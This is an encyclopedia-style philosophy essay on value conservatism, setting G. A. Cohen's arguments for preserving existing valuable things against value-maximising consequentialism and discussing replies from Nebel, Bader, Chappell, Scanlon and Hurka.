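# Conserving Existing Value Against Replacement by Something Better

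## The choice between keeping a valuable thing and replacing it with a better one

Value conservatism is the view that there is a reason to preserve existing valuable things even when something of equal or greater value could replace them. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) gave the view its best-known defence in *Rescuing conservatism*. It concerns what people have reason to do when they could exchange paintings, old buildings, institutions, friendships or people for better ones. Cohen was a socialist, and "conservatism" here has little to do with political parties. Value conservatism conflicts with value-maximising consequentialism, the view that one ought always to do what leads to the greatest total value.

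Suppose a town owns a bronze statue worth 10 on a scale of how good things are. A sculptor offers to melt it down and cast a new one worth 12. No other bronze is available, so the town can have only one of the statues. The 10 and the 12 include everything that makes either option better or worse, such as beauty, age, the pleasure of passers-by, the sculptor's effort, and any grief at the loss. If the old statue's history makes it better, that value is already included in the 10.

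A value-maximiser must say that the town should melt the statue. Sass's *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* uses a standard formulation of this view, on which an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative yields more total value. Keeping the statue yields 10 and melting it yields 12, so keeping it is wrong. The town would be just as obliged to melt it for a new statue worth 10.01, and to melt the replacement if another sculptor offered a slightly better design a year later. If keeping and melting each yielded exactly 10, either choice would be permissible.

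Many people balk at replacing a valuable thing with a better one, and Sass gives a case that helps explain why. An old building is valuable for its history and beauty, and a new one on the same site would be equally valuable as a convenient office. It seems fitting to regret destroying the old building more than passing up the chance to build the new one. If so, there is a stronger reason to keep the old building when the two are equal in value, and it would be odd if that reason vanished once the new one was even slightly more valuable. Sass also gives the consequentialist reply that people who are told the old building is worth less may still think of it as worth more, in which case their judgement is consistent with maximising value. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) similarly argues that people's judgements about Cohen's own cases do not favour his thesis over ordinary accounts of value.

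Resistance to replacement is stronger when people are involved. *Against Conservatism About Value* rejects the conservative principle but grants its intuitive pull, which it illustrates with a button that would swap your children or your spouse for slightly better ones. Hardly anyone would press it. But a maximiser can count the broken tie between a parent and a particular child as a loss, so the button is not a clean test of the principle. The statue is a cleaner test because nobody has to be attached to it. If there is still a reason not to melt a statue that no one in the town especially loves, it has to come from the statue and not from anyone's feelings about it. But the intuition is weaker in this case, and some people will not have it at all.

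Value conservatives claim that the town has a pro tanto reason to keep its statue, that is, a reason that counts in favour of keeping it but can be outweighed. As Nebel (2021) explains in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, one can have reason to do something even when one ought not to do it. If the new statue were worth 500, a conservative might well melt down the old one, worth 10, and would regret it, whereas a maximiser would have nothing to regret because the new statue is worth fifty times as much. Conservatives also need not object to every small upgrade. Sass mentions an artist who destroys one painting in the course of making a better one, and thinks it implausible that the artist ought to have kept the first.

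### Instrumental, final and intrinsic value

Some swaps give nobody a reason for regret. Nebel imagines that you find a ten-dollar bill on the footpath, and as you pick it up, a ten-dollar bill flies out of your pocket and into the hands of the stranger who dropped the first one. Money has instrumental value, which is the value of a means to something else, and one bill is as good a means as another.

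Statues and friendships are different, at least on most people's view. They have final value, which is the value a thing has for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. (Some authors, including Nebel, call this "noninstrumental value".) Philosophers long equated final value with intrinsic value, the value a thing has because of its internal properties, such as its shape, its colour or how its parts fit together. Christine Korsgaard argued in 1983 that this conflated two distinctions. As Langton (2007) describes Korsgaard's proposal, the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic concerns how things have value, while the distinction between ends and means concerns how people value things.

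*A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) uses Princess Diana's dress as an example of something whose final value is not intrinsic. A tailor could make an exact copy, with the same cut, cloth and colour and every other internal property that anyone could see or measure. But people value the original because it belonged to Diana, which would not be true of the copy.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that someone who idolises Diana does not value her dress simply as a means of feeling connected to her. They grant that the wish for a connection may be part of what causes the attitude, but deny that this makes the attitude instrumental. They compare the dress to a wilderness that humans have never touched, which would keep its value for us even if we could never go there. Their other examples include Napoleon's hat. They observe that if many of his hats survive, each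 may be worth considerably less, so a thing's final value can depend on what else exists.

Final value is the kind that matters for conservatism. Intuitively, there is reason to keep Diana's dress even if something equally valuable could replace it, so Nebel concludes that a conservative should speak of final value and not only of intrinsic value. Cohen used "intrinsic" loosely, to mean value that does not depend on a thing's consequences. Likewise, the 10 in the statue case can include value that the statue has because of who made it or what happened in front of it.

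### The thing and the value it bears

The statue is a bearer of value, and the 10 is the amount of value it bears. A maximiser who cares only about amounts values the statue for its 10, much as people value a ten-dollar bill, and would replace it with something that brings 12. *Finding Oneself in the Other* (Bader 2013), a review of Cohen's book of the same name, quotes his complaint that on such a view the bearers of value are "in a deep sense, dispensable".

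Nebel finds an attitude like the maximiser's in Plato, at least on one common reading. In the *Symposium*, the priestess Diotima teaches that all beautiful people share the same beauty, so love should be directed at beauty itself rather than at any of them. A lover who accepted this would have no particular reason to stay with any one person. Cohen thinks this mistakes the object of love, because the individual deserves care rather than the beauty that the individual happens to have.

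Still, caring about the bearer of value does not commit anyone to keeping it. Suppose, in Nebel's example, that you lose one of Diana's dresses in acquiring another of hers that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. It is not obvious that you have more to regret than you would if both dresses had been merely useful. You might care about each dress for its own sake and still readily accept the exchange. Cohen's distinction explains what may be wrong with the maximiser's attitude, but concluding that the town should keep its statue requires a further argument that a thing that matters for its own sake should not be traded in.

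### Why utilitarians seem committed to replacement

Utilitarian theories call for such trades most plainly. Classical utilitarians count only happiness or pleasure. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that reason requires us to maximise the net total of pleasure (Skelton 2016, *Rashdall, Hastings*). Suppose a woman has forty happy years ahead of her, and her death would make room for a new person who would have forty-five years just as happy. If nothing else differs, the total is higher if she dies. According to Nebel, classical utilitarians believe that morality can require us to end a worthwhile life in order to create another. They can reply that real killings spread fear and grief, and that nobody can ever know that the total will be higher. This is sound practical advice, but it concerns side effects. Without those, the woman's life still counts for no more than the happiness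 in it.

Ideal utilitarians count more kinds of things as good than other utilitarians do, but they still judge acts by the total good produced. Skelton's *Ideal Utilitarianism* defines their position as the claim that the only fundamental requirement of morality is to promote a plurality of intrinsic goods. Its main exponents were G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, who both published their chief works on ethics in the first decade of the twentieth century. Moore at first held that "duty" simply means the act that will cause more good to exist in the universe than any alternative. He gave up this definition after Bertrand Russell objected that a person could accept that an act would have the best results and still sensibly ask why he should do it. In *Ethics* (1912), Moore relied instead on a claim he took to be self-evident, that it is always wrong knowingly to make the world worse, on the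 whole, than it would have been had one acted differently. By this standard, the town that keeps its old statue acts wrongly, because it knowingly makes the world worse by 2 than it would have been with the replacement.

Rashdall's version had much the same structure. He wrote that the right action is always the one that will produce the greatest amount of good, so far as the agent has the means of knowing. His goods were virtue, intellectual activity, affection and pleasure. Friendships count as affection, so if ending one would free two people for other friendships with somewhat more affection, the total good would be greater if it ended. Beautiful objects are not among these goods, so a painting could count only through what it does for the people who look at it, and a better painting would presumably do more for them.

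Rashdall did not welcome conclusions of this kind. He disapproved of nearly all divorces, and he explained the common condemnation of killing the old and the sick by the intrinsic value of kindliness and affection. An ideal utilitarian can argue similarly that destroying a beautiful statue is vicious and that vice makes the world worse. If the town had left this out of its calculation, and the vice has a value of minus 3, then melting the statue has a total value of 9, and the town should keep it.

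That defense is limited. A new statue worth 14 would bring the total back to 11 and reverse the verdict, and Skelton points out that Rashdall allowed that enough of a lower good can outweigh a smaller amount of a higher one. Nebel also doubts that there is any vice to subtract. Rashdall understood virtue in terms of the value of a person's motives, and he thought this value can never make a difference when the person is deciding what to do. Someone who melts a statue to bring about more good also seems, by utilitarian standards, to have a rather good motive.

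### Four different acts

"The statue has value", "the town should have this statue" and "the town should have more statues" are different claims that are easy to confuse. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen noticed how much such claims can differ. A person who values Diana's dress may think that it ought to be preserved without thinking that the world is better because the dress exists. Or the person may think only that it would be bad if the dress ceased to exist, or only that it would be bad if someone wilfully destroyed it. We therefore need to distinguish four acts, and the statue can illustrate all of them.

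In the original case, the town must destroy the statue, worth 10, to get a replacement worth 12. Value conservatives and maximisers disagree most sharply about this case.

The town *lets the statue lapse* if it stops paying for repairs and the bronze corrodes. A rule that only forbade destruction would not cover this case, because nobody destroys anything. Cohen's view does cover it, since on Bader's account it sometimes requires people to actively preserve a thing. It is less clear how far this duty extends. Nebel gives the examples of sandcastles and chalk drawings on the pavement, which we may be sorry to lose but have no reason to make last as long as possible.

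If a second load of bronze arrives, the town can add a better statue beside the old one. It then has both, worth 22 together, and a value conservative has no complaint. The view gives a reason to keep old things but doesn't oppose adding new ones, though a new one can make an old one less rare and so less valuable, as with Napoleon's hats.

*Declining to create the better statue* means leaving that second load of bronze in the yard. The town still has its 10 and has destroyed nothing, but a maximiser counts this as a serious failure. With spare bronze available, the best result is 22. A town that casts the new statue and then smashes the old one for no reason has 12, which is 10 short of the best. A town that keeps the old statue and casts nothing has 10, which is 12 short. The maximiser must therefore rank the town that never commissioned a second statue below the town that commissioned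 one and wrecked the first. Few people would rank them that way, and a value conservative can explain this by pointing to a reason for sparing the old statue that doesn't apply to a statue nobody has made.

Humanity as a whole may one day face the same choice. If we could make artificial minds better than our own, should they replace us?

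## G. A. Cohen's case for keeping particular valuable things

Cohen was a professor at All Souls, an Oxford college without undergraduates, when someone proposed that the college accept money from outside sources. Otsuka (2012) reports in his *Editor's Preface* to *Finding Oneself in the Other* that this proposal prompted Cohen to set out the case for conservatism. The posthumous collection contains the fullest version of Cohen's essay on the subject.

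A draft of Cohen's essay was circulating by November 2007 under the title "A Truth in Conservatism: rescuing conservatism from the conservatives". Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, recommended it as a topic for Thanksgiving dinner and was a little surprised that the tabloids had not noticed a Marxist endorsing conservatism without giving up socialism. Cohen sent the finished essay, his last completed piece of philosophy, to the editors of a volume in honour of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in March 2009, some months before he died. By then he had agreed to remove All Souls, his own college, from the essay for fear that critics would mock him for defending an exclusive institution. The version published in 2011 uses a fictional liberal arts college instead and omits a short section on identity and tradition. Otsuka restored both All Souls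 and the missing section, and remarked that he was preserving a valuable thing that might otherwise be lost.

Cohen had held conservative opinions for decades, though only "on many matters that are not matters of justice". He called this small-c conservatism. He continued to oppose large-C Conservatism, the politics of the British Conservative Party and the right, because he thought it conserved injustice. McPherson (2019), in *Existential Conservatism*, repeats the conservative philosopher Roger Scruton's story that Cohen refused to teach a seminar with him after Scruton published *The Meaning of Conservatism*, but later responded warmly to Scruton's books on architecture and hunting. Cohen's views are consistent because socialism is mainly about who should own and receive what, which leaves open other questions, such as whether a town should melt its statue.

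Cohen's egalitarianism and conservatism do conflict when a valuable thing owes its existence to injustice. A commenter on Harry's post found it odd that a Marxist would praise All Souls' independence so highly but mention the investments that pay for it only in a footnote. Cohen wrote that an egalitarian can also be a conservative by giving justice strict priority over other values, and Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, take him to give justice that priority himself. But in the sentences that follow, which McPherson quotes, Cohen declines to call himself so uncompromising an egalitarian. He was not sure we should regret that people made wonderful buildings and objects at the expense of gross injustice. As early as 1989 he had taken seriously the objection that if relieving misery always came first, nothing would be left to maintain cathedrals.

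### Particular value and personal value

Cohen describes two ways of valuing a thing for reasons other than the amount or type of value it has. A person can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to that person. By the time he finished the essay, he called these particular value and personal value. He adds, more briefly, that we must accept some things as given.

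The statue shows what Cohen means by particular value. He accepts that people first value it because it is beautiful, but claims that they then value the statue itself and not only its beauty. Another of his favourite examples was All Souls. He would oppose reforms that made the college better at promoting research but destroyed its identity, even if the resulting institution were more valuable. By "identity" he meant something social and cultural, and rather vague. The college could change in some ways and still keep it. Pugh and colleagues point out that All Souls has installed plumbing and electricity without becoming a different sort of place, whereas a glass tower in the middle of the main quad would make it one, even if the tower were beautiful and built over decades.

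Cohen also discusses the lyrics of two love songs. He thinks people want a lover to love them as the particular people who have their virtues, and not just as good bearers of those virtues. Someone whose partner leaves for a person with more of the same virtues has a complaint, even if the partner judged those virtues correctly.

A thing can have personal value even if it has little or no value of other kinds. Pugh and colleagues give the example of a bride who keeps her wedding dress and wouldn't exchange it for a finer one, because it is the dress she was married in. A stranger has no such relation to the dress. Cohen thinks attachments like this come from a need to belong to something, and that this need also requires some things to belong to us.

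Both grounds can apply to the same thing, and Cohen's example is human beings. One reason to preserve them is that they exhibit a certain form of value, and we have the additional reason that "they are us". Cohen says he would not want genetic manipulation to remove all our bad features, including envy. He conjectures that this is partly because those features help make us the particular creatures we cherish.

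Personal value is much easier to accept than particular value, since even a maximiser can count a broken attachment as a loss. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we become attached to valuable things that make up part of our lives, that severing the attachment is painful, and that this is a reason to favour a thing someone is attached to over a thing no one is. But this gives little reason to keep a statue that nobody loves. Cohen wanted to say that its destruction would be regrettable too, so the distinctive part of his view depends on particular value.

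Pugh and colleagues offer a good test of how strong particular value is when nothing else supports it. Michelangelo has finished his *David*, and he has just enough of a rare material left to carve an Eve that is more beautiful still. As soon as he finishes the Eve, he thinks of an even better sculpture, but he would have to destroy the Eve to make it. They find the case for replacing the Eve much better than the case for replacing the *David* would be, because the *David* has a long history of admiration and the Eve has none. They conclude that reasons from personal value, which on their view often comes from a shared history, are typically stronger than reasons from particular value.

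Cohen could accept this, since he needs only some reason to spare the Eve. The example is also slightly unfair to him, because artists have a special freedom to rework what they have just made, and we might object more if a stranger smashed the Eve to make something better. Still, the reason to spare it seems very weak. If a thing's mere existence and value give us so little reason to spare it when it has no past and no admirers, they may not be much of the reason to spare the *David* either.

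### Accepting some things as given

Cohen's example of a failure to accept the given is a man whose body is already largely artificial. He surveys his remaining flesh, including parts of his brain, and replaces whatever is defective with perfect artificial parts. Cohen finds this "ghastly", and he thinks most people's reaction shows that everyone is conservative to some degree. Pugh and colleagues are less sure that it is ghastly.

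The value of what the man throws away does not easily explain Cohen's reaction, because the discarded bits are defective. One could say that the man himself is a particular valuable thing and is gradually disappearing. Cohen gives a different and broader explanation, that certain things "are to be taken as they come" and we should not try to shape or control them. He calls the attitude of universal mastery over everything repugnant and, at the limit, insane.

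Cohen did not develop this much further, because he considered it too deep to explore in the essay. He hints at it in the opening pages, where he borrows Hegel's thought that a subject can be at home in something other than itself. He also recalls Jesus in the Garden of Gethsemane, who asks God to take away the suffering to come and then submits to God's will instead of his own. Cohen says this is connected to his conservatism, but that nobody has yet worked out how.

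McPherson defends "existential conservatism", a habit of seeking out, appreciating and conserving what is good in the world as it is. He contrasts the existential conservative with the radical progressive, who rejects the present for an ideal future, and with people who want to return to a golden age. He allows for reform, and thinks people who appreciate what is good are better at it. His main concern is whether life is worthwhile despite evil and suffering, and he thinks gratitude for what we have been given helps us to answer yes. Nebel uses the same term for the first of three views he distinguishes, the claim that we have reason to preserve any existing thing that has final value. That claim is close to Cohen's idea of particular value and involves no general attitude to the world.

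McPherson thinks Cohen's other two grounds rest on accepting the given, since valuable things and personal attachments are themselves part of what is given. I doubt Cohen needed that basis, because a person can cherish a painting while wanting to change nearly everything else.

Cohen also defends the remark about insanity. He argues that if nothing outside our will limits it, then nothing is important enough to make our choices matter, and we lose our reasons to want anything. This is a plausible argument against someone who thinks value comes entirely from our choices, but it doesn't apply to the maximiser, who believes that beauty and happiness matter whatever anyone wills and wants to melt the statue for that reason.

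McPherson claims that Cohen's conservatism conflicts with Cohen's own theory of justice. Cohen was a luck egalitarian. He held that inequalities are unjust and call for redress when they result from brute luck, such as being born poor or without marketable talents, but not when they result from genuine choice. Borrowing a phrase that David Wiggins used of John Rawls, McPherson accuses luck egalitarians of a "metaphysical crusade against contingency". He thinks they encourage people to compare themselves with others, and to feel indignation and envy where they might have felt gratitude. He believes justice should aim at everyone having enough, and that Cohen's conservatism gives Cohen a reason to agree.

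I think the conflict is narrower than this. Cohen said that *some* things must be accepted as given, and the distribution of income need not be one of them. A government can tax the lucky and pay the unlucky without changing anyone's talents or character. But the conflict is real where people could address bad luck by changing the talents themselves. Pugh and colleagues argue that luck egalitarianism supports strong forms of genetic enhancement, because nobody chooses their genes. McPherson observes that some luck egalitarians have favoured genetic engineering as a matter of justice, and that Cohen opposed it. Cohen would have to decide here whether justice or accepting the given comes first, and it is unclear what he would have decided, because he hesitated to give justice strict priority.

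### The vessel argument and the argument from regret

Cohen's main argument is for particular value. In a passage Nebel quotes, he considers someone who happily replaces a fine statue with one that is only somewhat better, when making the new statue requires destroying the old. He says this person wrongly treats the old statue as having had only the instrumental value "of being a vessel of aesthetic value".

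1. The statue has final value, so it is worth caring about for its own sake.
2. To treat the statue as a mere vessel is to care about it only as a means of having a certain amount of value in the world.
3. Anyone who happily swaps the statue for a slightly better one treats it as a mere vessel.
4. So the happy swapper treats a thing with final value as though it had only instrumental value, which is a mistake.
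5. So there is reason to regret the statue's destruction as such, whatever replaces it, and there is reason to keep it.

Cohen supports the third step with an observation about the word "cherish". When you acquire something valuable, you can properly say that you will value it until something better comes along, but not that you will cherish it until then. Saying you will cherish it until then might be a correct prediction, but it couldn't express a decision to cherish the thing. According to Cohen, if you would happily exchange your Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso, you don't cherish the Tintoretto.

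A closely related argument concerns regret. Things with final value are worthy of being cherished, and we do not regard a thing as worthy of being cherished if we think there would be no reason to regret its destruction as such. People who care only about amounts of value never have such a reason, because a better replacement leaves them with nothing to regret. So they fail to regard the statue as worthy of being cherished, which is a mistake.

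A utilitarian can reject the first premise of this argument and say that nothing is worthy of being cherished in Cohen's sense. Attachment may be good for people because it makes their lives better, even if no painting merits it. This position is consistent, but it has an unpleasant consequence when applied to people. It would mean that a mother's devotion to her particular child is useful but that nothing about the child makes it appropriate.

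Cohen is more convincing when he says that we should respond to the kind of value a thing has as well as the amount. Nebel finds the same idea in Robert Nozick, who wrote that in responding to someone's value "we act for his sake", and not just for the sake of the value. Nebel agrees with this idea but objects to what Cohen infers from it.

### Does caring about the thing rule out the trade?

The word "happily" is important in the third step. Suppose the town melts its statue with sorrow, because it has decided the new one will be better. The town doesn't treat the old statue as a mere vessel, so the first four steps give Cohen no grounds to object. Those steps are about the attitude we should have, and the fifth adds a claim about what we have reason to do.

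When we regret losing something, we usually also have a reason to preserve it. It would be strange to say that the loss of the statue is regrettable in itself but irrelevant to the town's decision whether to melt it. Still, we may be sorry to lose sandcastles and have no reason to preserve them. Cohen made an exception for things that by their nature don't last, such as bonfires and shooting stars. A bronze statue can last, so the exception doesn't weaken his case for keeping it. But the exception does show that he can't infer a reason to preserve something from regret at its loss without saying something about what kind of thing it is.

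Nebel identifies the gap in Cohen's argument more exactly. Cohen has ruled out one justification for replacing a thing with something better, namely that we should care about value itself and the things that have it are only containers, but there might be others.

Nebel compares swapping one banknote for another with swapping one Diana dress for another. Cohen can explain why you have nothing to regret when you swap banknotes, because money is a mere vessel of value. If his explanation is right, you should have something to regret when you swap the dresses, which have final value. But you could be content with that exchange too, without making the maximiser's mistake of treating the dresses as mere vessels.

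Cohen could reply that in this case you value having a dress of Diana's, and any of them would do, so you don't value the particular dress you lost. If you had, you would regret losing it. This may well be true of many collectors, but the reply risks turning Cohen's claim into a definition. If willingness to trade is enough to show that someone doesn't value the particular thing, then no example could count against him, and we would still need to know why people should value particular things in this demanding way.

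A better reply is that you do have something to regret, but very little. Cohen's thesis is about pro tanto reasons, and he refused to say how much weight they have, so he can allow that they are almost negligible when the two things are so alike. These reasons are obviously not negligible with people, since nobody would be content to lose one child and gain another, however similar the children were. But Cohen's principle is supposed to cover everything that has final value, including dresses. Our feelings about children might be so strong because of something special about people, so their strength doesn't show that the same principle applies to dresses.

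### Chappell's utilitarian reply

Even with people, a utilitarian may be able to accept what Cohen says about bearers of value. Richard Yetter Chappell argues for this in *Value Receptacles* (2015). He concedes that a crude form of utilitarianism treats people as receptacles. On that view, only the total amount of well-being matters in itself, and one person's well-being can replace another's as one banknote can replace another. But a utilitarian can say that each person's well-being matters separately, for that person's sake. There are then as many ultimate ends as there are people, and none is fungible with another.

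Suppose a utilitarian can save either of two strangers but not both, and they have equally good lives ahead of them. On the crude view, she should be indifferent, as she would be between two ten-dollar bills. On Chappell's view, she should be torn, and whichever stranger she saves, she has reason to regret the other's death, which the survivor's life does not cancel. If one stranger had more to gain, she would still save that one. So she can care about each person as a separate end and always choose the greater good.

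The same reply seems to apply to statues. A town could value its old statue as an end in itself, melt it down to make the better one, and still regret losing that particular statue. Cohen's argument from regret assumes that someone who always chooses the greater good must care only about amounts of value. If Chappell is right, this assumption is false, and Cohen's objection applies to utilitarians who care only about amounts of value, but not to the choices utilitarians make.

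Cohen might answer that this sort of caring is too easily overridden. He wrote that valuable things "command a certain loyalty". A collector might weep over her Tintoretto but still give it up for any slightly better painting, and then give up that painting on the same terms. Her tears may be sincere, but it's hard to call her loyal. Yet a small difference would also decide the choice of a father who loves both his daughters and would rescue whichever was in slightly greater danger, and he is not disloyal to the other.

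I think the father's case differs from the collector's and the town's because both daughters already exist. The father gives up one daughter's safety for the sake of the other. When the collector or the town commissions a replacement, the new painting or statue does not exist yet, so they cannot be acting for its sake. If well-being matters for the sake of the person who has it, a utilitarian needs some further reason to count the well-being of people who will exist only if someone else dies to make room for them. Chappell's view about the separateness of persons does not by itself give a utilitarian that reason, though there may be other grounds for thinking it good to create happy people.

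This answer fits what Cohen says about the future. According to Bader, Cohen's bias can apply equally to things that exist now and things that will exist whatever we do. It excludes only things whose existence depends on our choice. So it covers a statue that a sculptor is certain to cast next year, but not the statue that requires melting the old one. But the argument now depends on the claim that we owe nothing to things we might bring into existence. The vessel argument doesn't include this claim, and a utilitarian is likely to dispute it.

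### Particular value as an additional amount

Although Cohen says much against maximising, he wanted his conservatism to be compatible with consequentialism. Bader therefore interprets particular value as something we can add to a thing's other value and weigh against the value of alternatives. Suppose a town could replace a statue worth 10 with a new one worth 12. If the old statue gets another 3 for being an existing valuable thing, its total is 13, so the town should keep it.

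But once cast, the new statue would exist too, so it would also get an additional 3 and be worth 15. The town would then lose 13 and gain 15. The two additions cancel out, leaving the town ahead by 2, as the maximiser said in the first place.

Cohen could reply that the new statue's additional 3 should not count beforehand, because it depends on the choice the town is trying to make. Bader thinks this only postpones the problem. Once the town has melted the old statue, the new one exists and its particular value counts. The town should therefore dread the replacement before it happens and be glad of it afterwards. People sometimes change their minds this way about new buildings, but usually because they have come to know the building better. Cohen's reply implies that they should expect to change their minds even if they learn nothing new.

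Bad things raise another difficulty. If existing makes a good thing count for more, one might expect it to make a bad thing count as worse. A hideous monument worth minus 10 might then count as minus 13 because it exists, so the town would do well to replace it with an even uglier one worth minus 12. Once built, the new monument would count as minus 15, and it would make sense to replace it with one worth minus 14. Each step would look like an improvement while the monuments got steadily worse. Cohen could avoid this by restricting the bias to good things, but Bader points out that Cohen does not explain why it should apply only to them.

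Bader thinks Cohen has tried to show that the bearers of value matter by giving them more value, which is still a way of caring about how much value there is. He suggests it would be more promising to say that existing valuable things have a status we must respect. This status does not have to be counted as extra value, and a hideous monument need not have it.

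## Scanlon on valuing something and promoting its value

Bader's suggestion that existing valuable things have a status we must respect assumes that there are ways to respond to value other than producing more of it. T. M. Scanlon defends this assumption in the second chapter of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where he attacks what he calls the teleological conception of value.

Hurka (2006), in *Value and Friendship*, divides this conception into two claims, that only states of affairs have value and that the only appropriate response to value is to promote it. A state of affairs is what a "that" clause describes, such as that Ann is happy or that the town has a fine statue. Promoting value means bringing valuable states of affairs into existence and preserving them, so a teleologist has a reason to keep the town's old statue, worth 10. But that reason is of the same kind as the reason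 to cast a new one worth 12, only weaker.

Teleologists need not be utilitarians, or even consequentialists. As Hurka explains, they can hold that a state of affairs is better from one person's point of view than from another's. An egoist who promotes only her own good is a teleologist, and so is a man who gives extra weight to the good of his family. Teleologists can also accept constraints, such as a rule against killing one person to save two, as long as they don't derive the constraints from value. So Scanlon can't refute the teleological conception just by showing that utilitarians would have to do something horrible.

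Scanlon finds the teleological conception plausible for pleasure and pain. If headaches are bad, it seems that we should try to have fewer of them. Hills (2008), in *Value, Reason and Hedonism*, argues that the conception may fail even for pleasure, but Scanlon's case doesn't depend on that. He thinks people have wrongly extended a model that suits pleasure to everything else. Scanlon (2023), in *Understanding Good of a Kind and Good for in Terms of Reasons*, recalls that he called this "the shadow of hedonism". Philosophers who no longer believe that pleasure is the only good may still assume that the point with other goods is always to have more of them. He also suspects the influence of Moore, who discussed goodness as part of a theory of right action and took right action to be whatever has the best consequences. These influences might explain why people hold the teleological conception,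 but they aren't evidence that it is false, so Scanlon relies on examples to show that.

### Friendship, science and human life

Someone who values friendship will want to keep her friends and make new ones, and she may encourage friendships between other people. Scanlon accepts this, but he says that she will first and foremost see reasons to be a good friend, which involves being loyal, caring about her friends' interests and spending time with them. These reasons can conflict with promoting friendship. Suppose Ann can win a place in a lively circle of five people by telling them a secret her old friend Ben confided to her. She would lose one friend and gain five. Scanlon says that betraying a friend to make several new ones, or so that other people could have more friends, would not show how much a person valued friendship. If anything, betraying Ben would show that Ann misunderstands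 what is valuable about friendship.

His other main example against the teleological conception is scientific knowledge. People who value science want more discoveries, but they also have reasons of other kinds. A researcher has reason to report results that embarrass her, and people who will never run an experiment have reason to learn what others have found and to admire it. A researcher who forged data to win a grant that paid for ten honest discoveries might increase knowledge overall, but it would be odd to say that she valued science.

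Science is a weaker counterexample than friendship, though. A teleologist can say that knowledge grows through honest reporting, and that forgery usually does more damage than any grant could repair. Admiring a discovery is harder to explain as a way of promoting knowledge, but it rarely interferes with promoting it. The example shows more clearly that there are several ways to respond to science than that these responses conflict.

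The value of human life is the most important case for questions about replacement. Adams (2001), in *Scanlon's Contractualism*, quotes Scanlon's claim that appreciating this value is "primarily a matter of seeing human lives as something to be respected", which involves treating people as we owe it to them to treat them. If that is right, the classical utilitarian misunderstands the value of life in the case of the woman with forty happy years ahead of her, whose death would make room for someone with forty-five. The utilitarian asks how much good life there will be, but the value of the woman's life mainly gives people reasons to treat her in certain ways.

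Adams agrees that Scanlon's account captures an important part of the truth, but he thinks it is one-sided. The value of human life surely figures in people's reasons for having children, and those reasons can't be about giving anyone what we owe them, because the child doesn't exist yet. This seems correct, and Scanlon's word "primarily" leaves room for it. Adams's point adds a reason to create lives, but not one that could justify replacing them. A couple can have a child partly because human life is wonderful, and it doesn't follow that they could kill someone to make room for the child.

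### Valuing and buck-passing

On Scanlon's account, to value something is to take yourself to have reasons for holding certain positive attitudes and acting in certain ways towards it. The thing is valuable if those reasons are good ones. Adams quotes Scanlon's remark that understanding a thing's value often involves knowing "how it is to be valued", as well as how valuable it is.

The right attitudes and acts vary widely with the thing valued. Suikkanen, in *Buck-Passing Accounts of Value*, suggests that valuing classical music might require a disposition to listen to it with concentration, which isn't how people value football. Väyrynen, in *Resisting the Buck-Passing Account of Value*, points out that even a single quality, elegance, can call for different responses depending on whether it belongs to a philosophical argument, an outfit or a chord change.

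Scanlon combines this with an argument that being good or valuable does not itself provide reasons. Suppose a friend asks why she should visit a certain resort, and you say that it is pleasant. That is a reason to go. If you add that the resort is also good, you don't seem to have given her another reason. On his view, to be valuable is to have other properties that provide reasons. He calls this a buck-passing account because it attributes the reasons to those properties rather than to value itself.

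Someone who holds this account would understandably be suspicious of the teleological conception. On this account, our reasons come from particular properties, such as a resort's being pleasant or a discovery's casting light on the causes of cancer, so there is no single quantity to maximize. We might naturally think we should produce as much goodness as possible if goodness were itself a single property that came in amounts and gave us reasons. Instead, we have to ask what each property gives us reason to do. Scanlon says that we have reason to applaud the discovery and to support more research of that kind.

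But buck-passing doesn't tell us which responses are right. Väyrynen notes that it is compatible with hedonism. A hedonist could say that only an experience's being pleasant gives us reasons, and that these are always reasons to produce as much pleasure as we can. This hedonist would be both a buck-passer and a teleologist. Conversely, Suikkanen points out that people who reject buck-passing can still think that we should protect some valuable things, such as friendships, and not maximise them. So Scanlon could be wrong about where reasons come from but right that promotion is only one response among many.

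This matters because the objections to buck-passing are fairly serious. Adams says that if we have reason to value something, "surely that is because it is valuable". When he imagines choosing between two books for a course, he can list what is good about each, but his judgement that one is better overall doesn't follow logically from the list, so it seems to be a further part of his reason for choosing it. Scanlon now accepts that goodness can sometimes be a reason in its own right. A carpenter picks a hammer for its weight and balance, but someone buying the carpenter a present may pick it because it is a good hammer. Neither Adams's objection nor Scanlon's concession helps to defend Ann. Adams also rejects the purely teleological conception of value, and says that his doubts about buck-passing don't affect that part of Scanlon's argument.

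### Hurka's reply

Hurka thinks a teleologist can agree with nearly everything Scanlon says about friendship. His reply starts from the idea that friendship is a higher-level good, which consists of appropriate attitudes to other goods and evils. Moore held a version of this view, on which friendship is mostly admiration for another person's good qualities, chiefly their good taste in beautiful things. Hurka broadens the view to include other attitudes. A friend wants you to be happy, knowledgeable and successful, tries to help, is pleased when you are, and hates it when you suffer. Friends also enjoy each other's company, but Hurka doesn't think this is central to the value of friendship, since two people who merely find each other funny might spend a lot of time together without caring about each other.

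He adds that the goods in a friend's life have agent-relative value, meaning they are worth more from your point of view than the same goods in a stranger's life. They can't have this extra value because she is your friend, since that explanation would be circular. Hurka says it comes from a shared history of doing good, for each other or for outsiders, and perhaps of suffering together. This also explains why two people who had only read about each other in the newspaper would not be friends, however much each cared about the other's good.

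Hurka holds that an attitude always has less value than its object. Moore thought that compassion for someone's pain is good, but not as good as the pain is bad, so a world with both is worse than a world with neither. Similarly, wanting a friend to be happy is good, but less good than her being happy.

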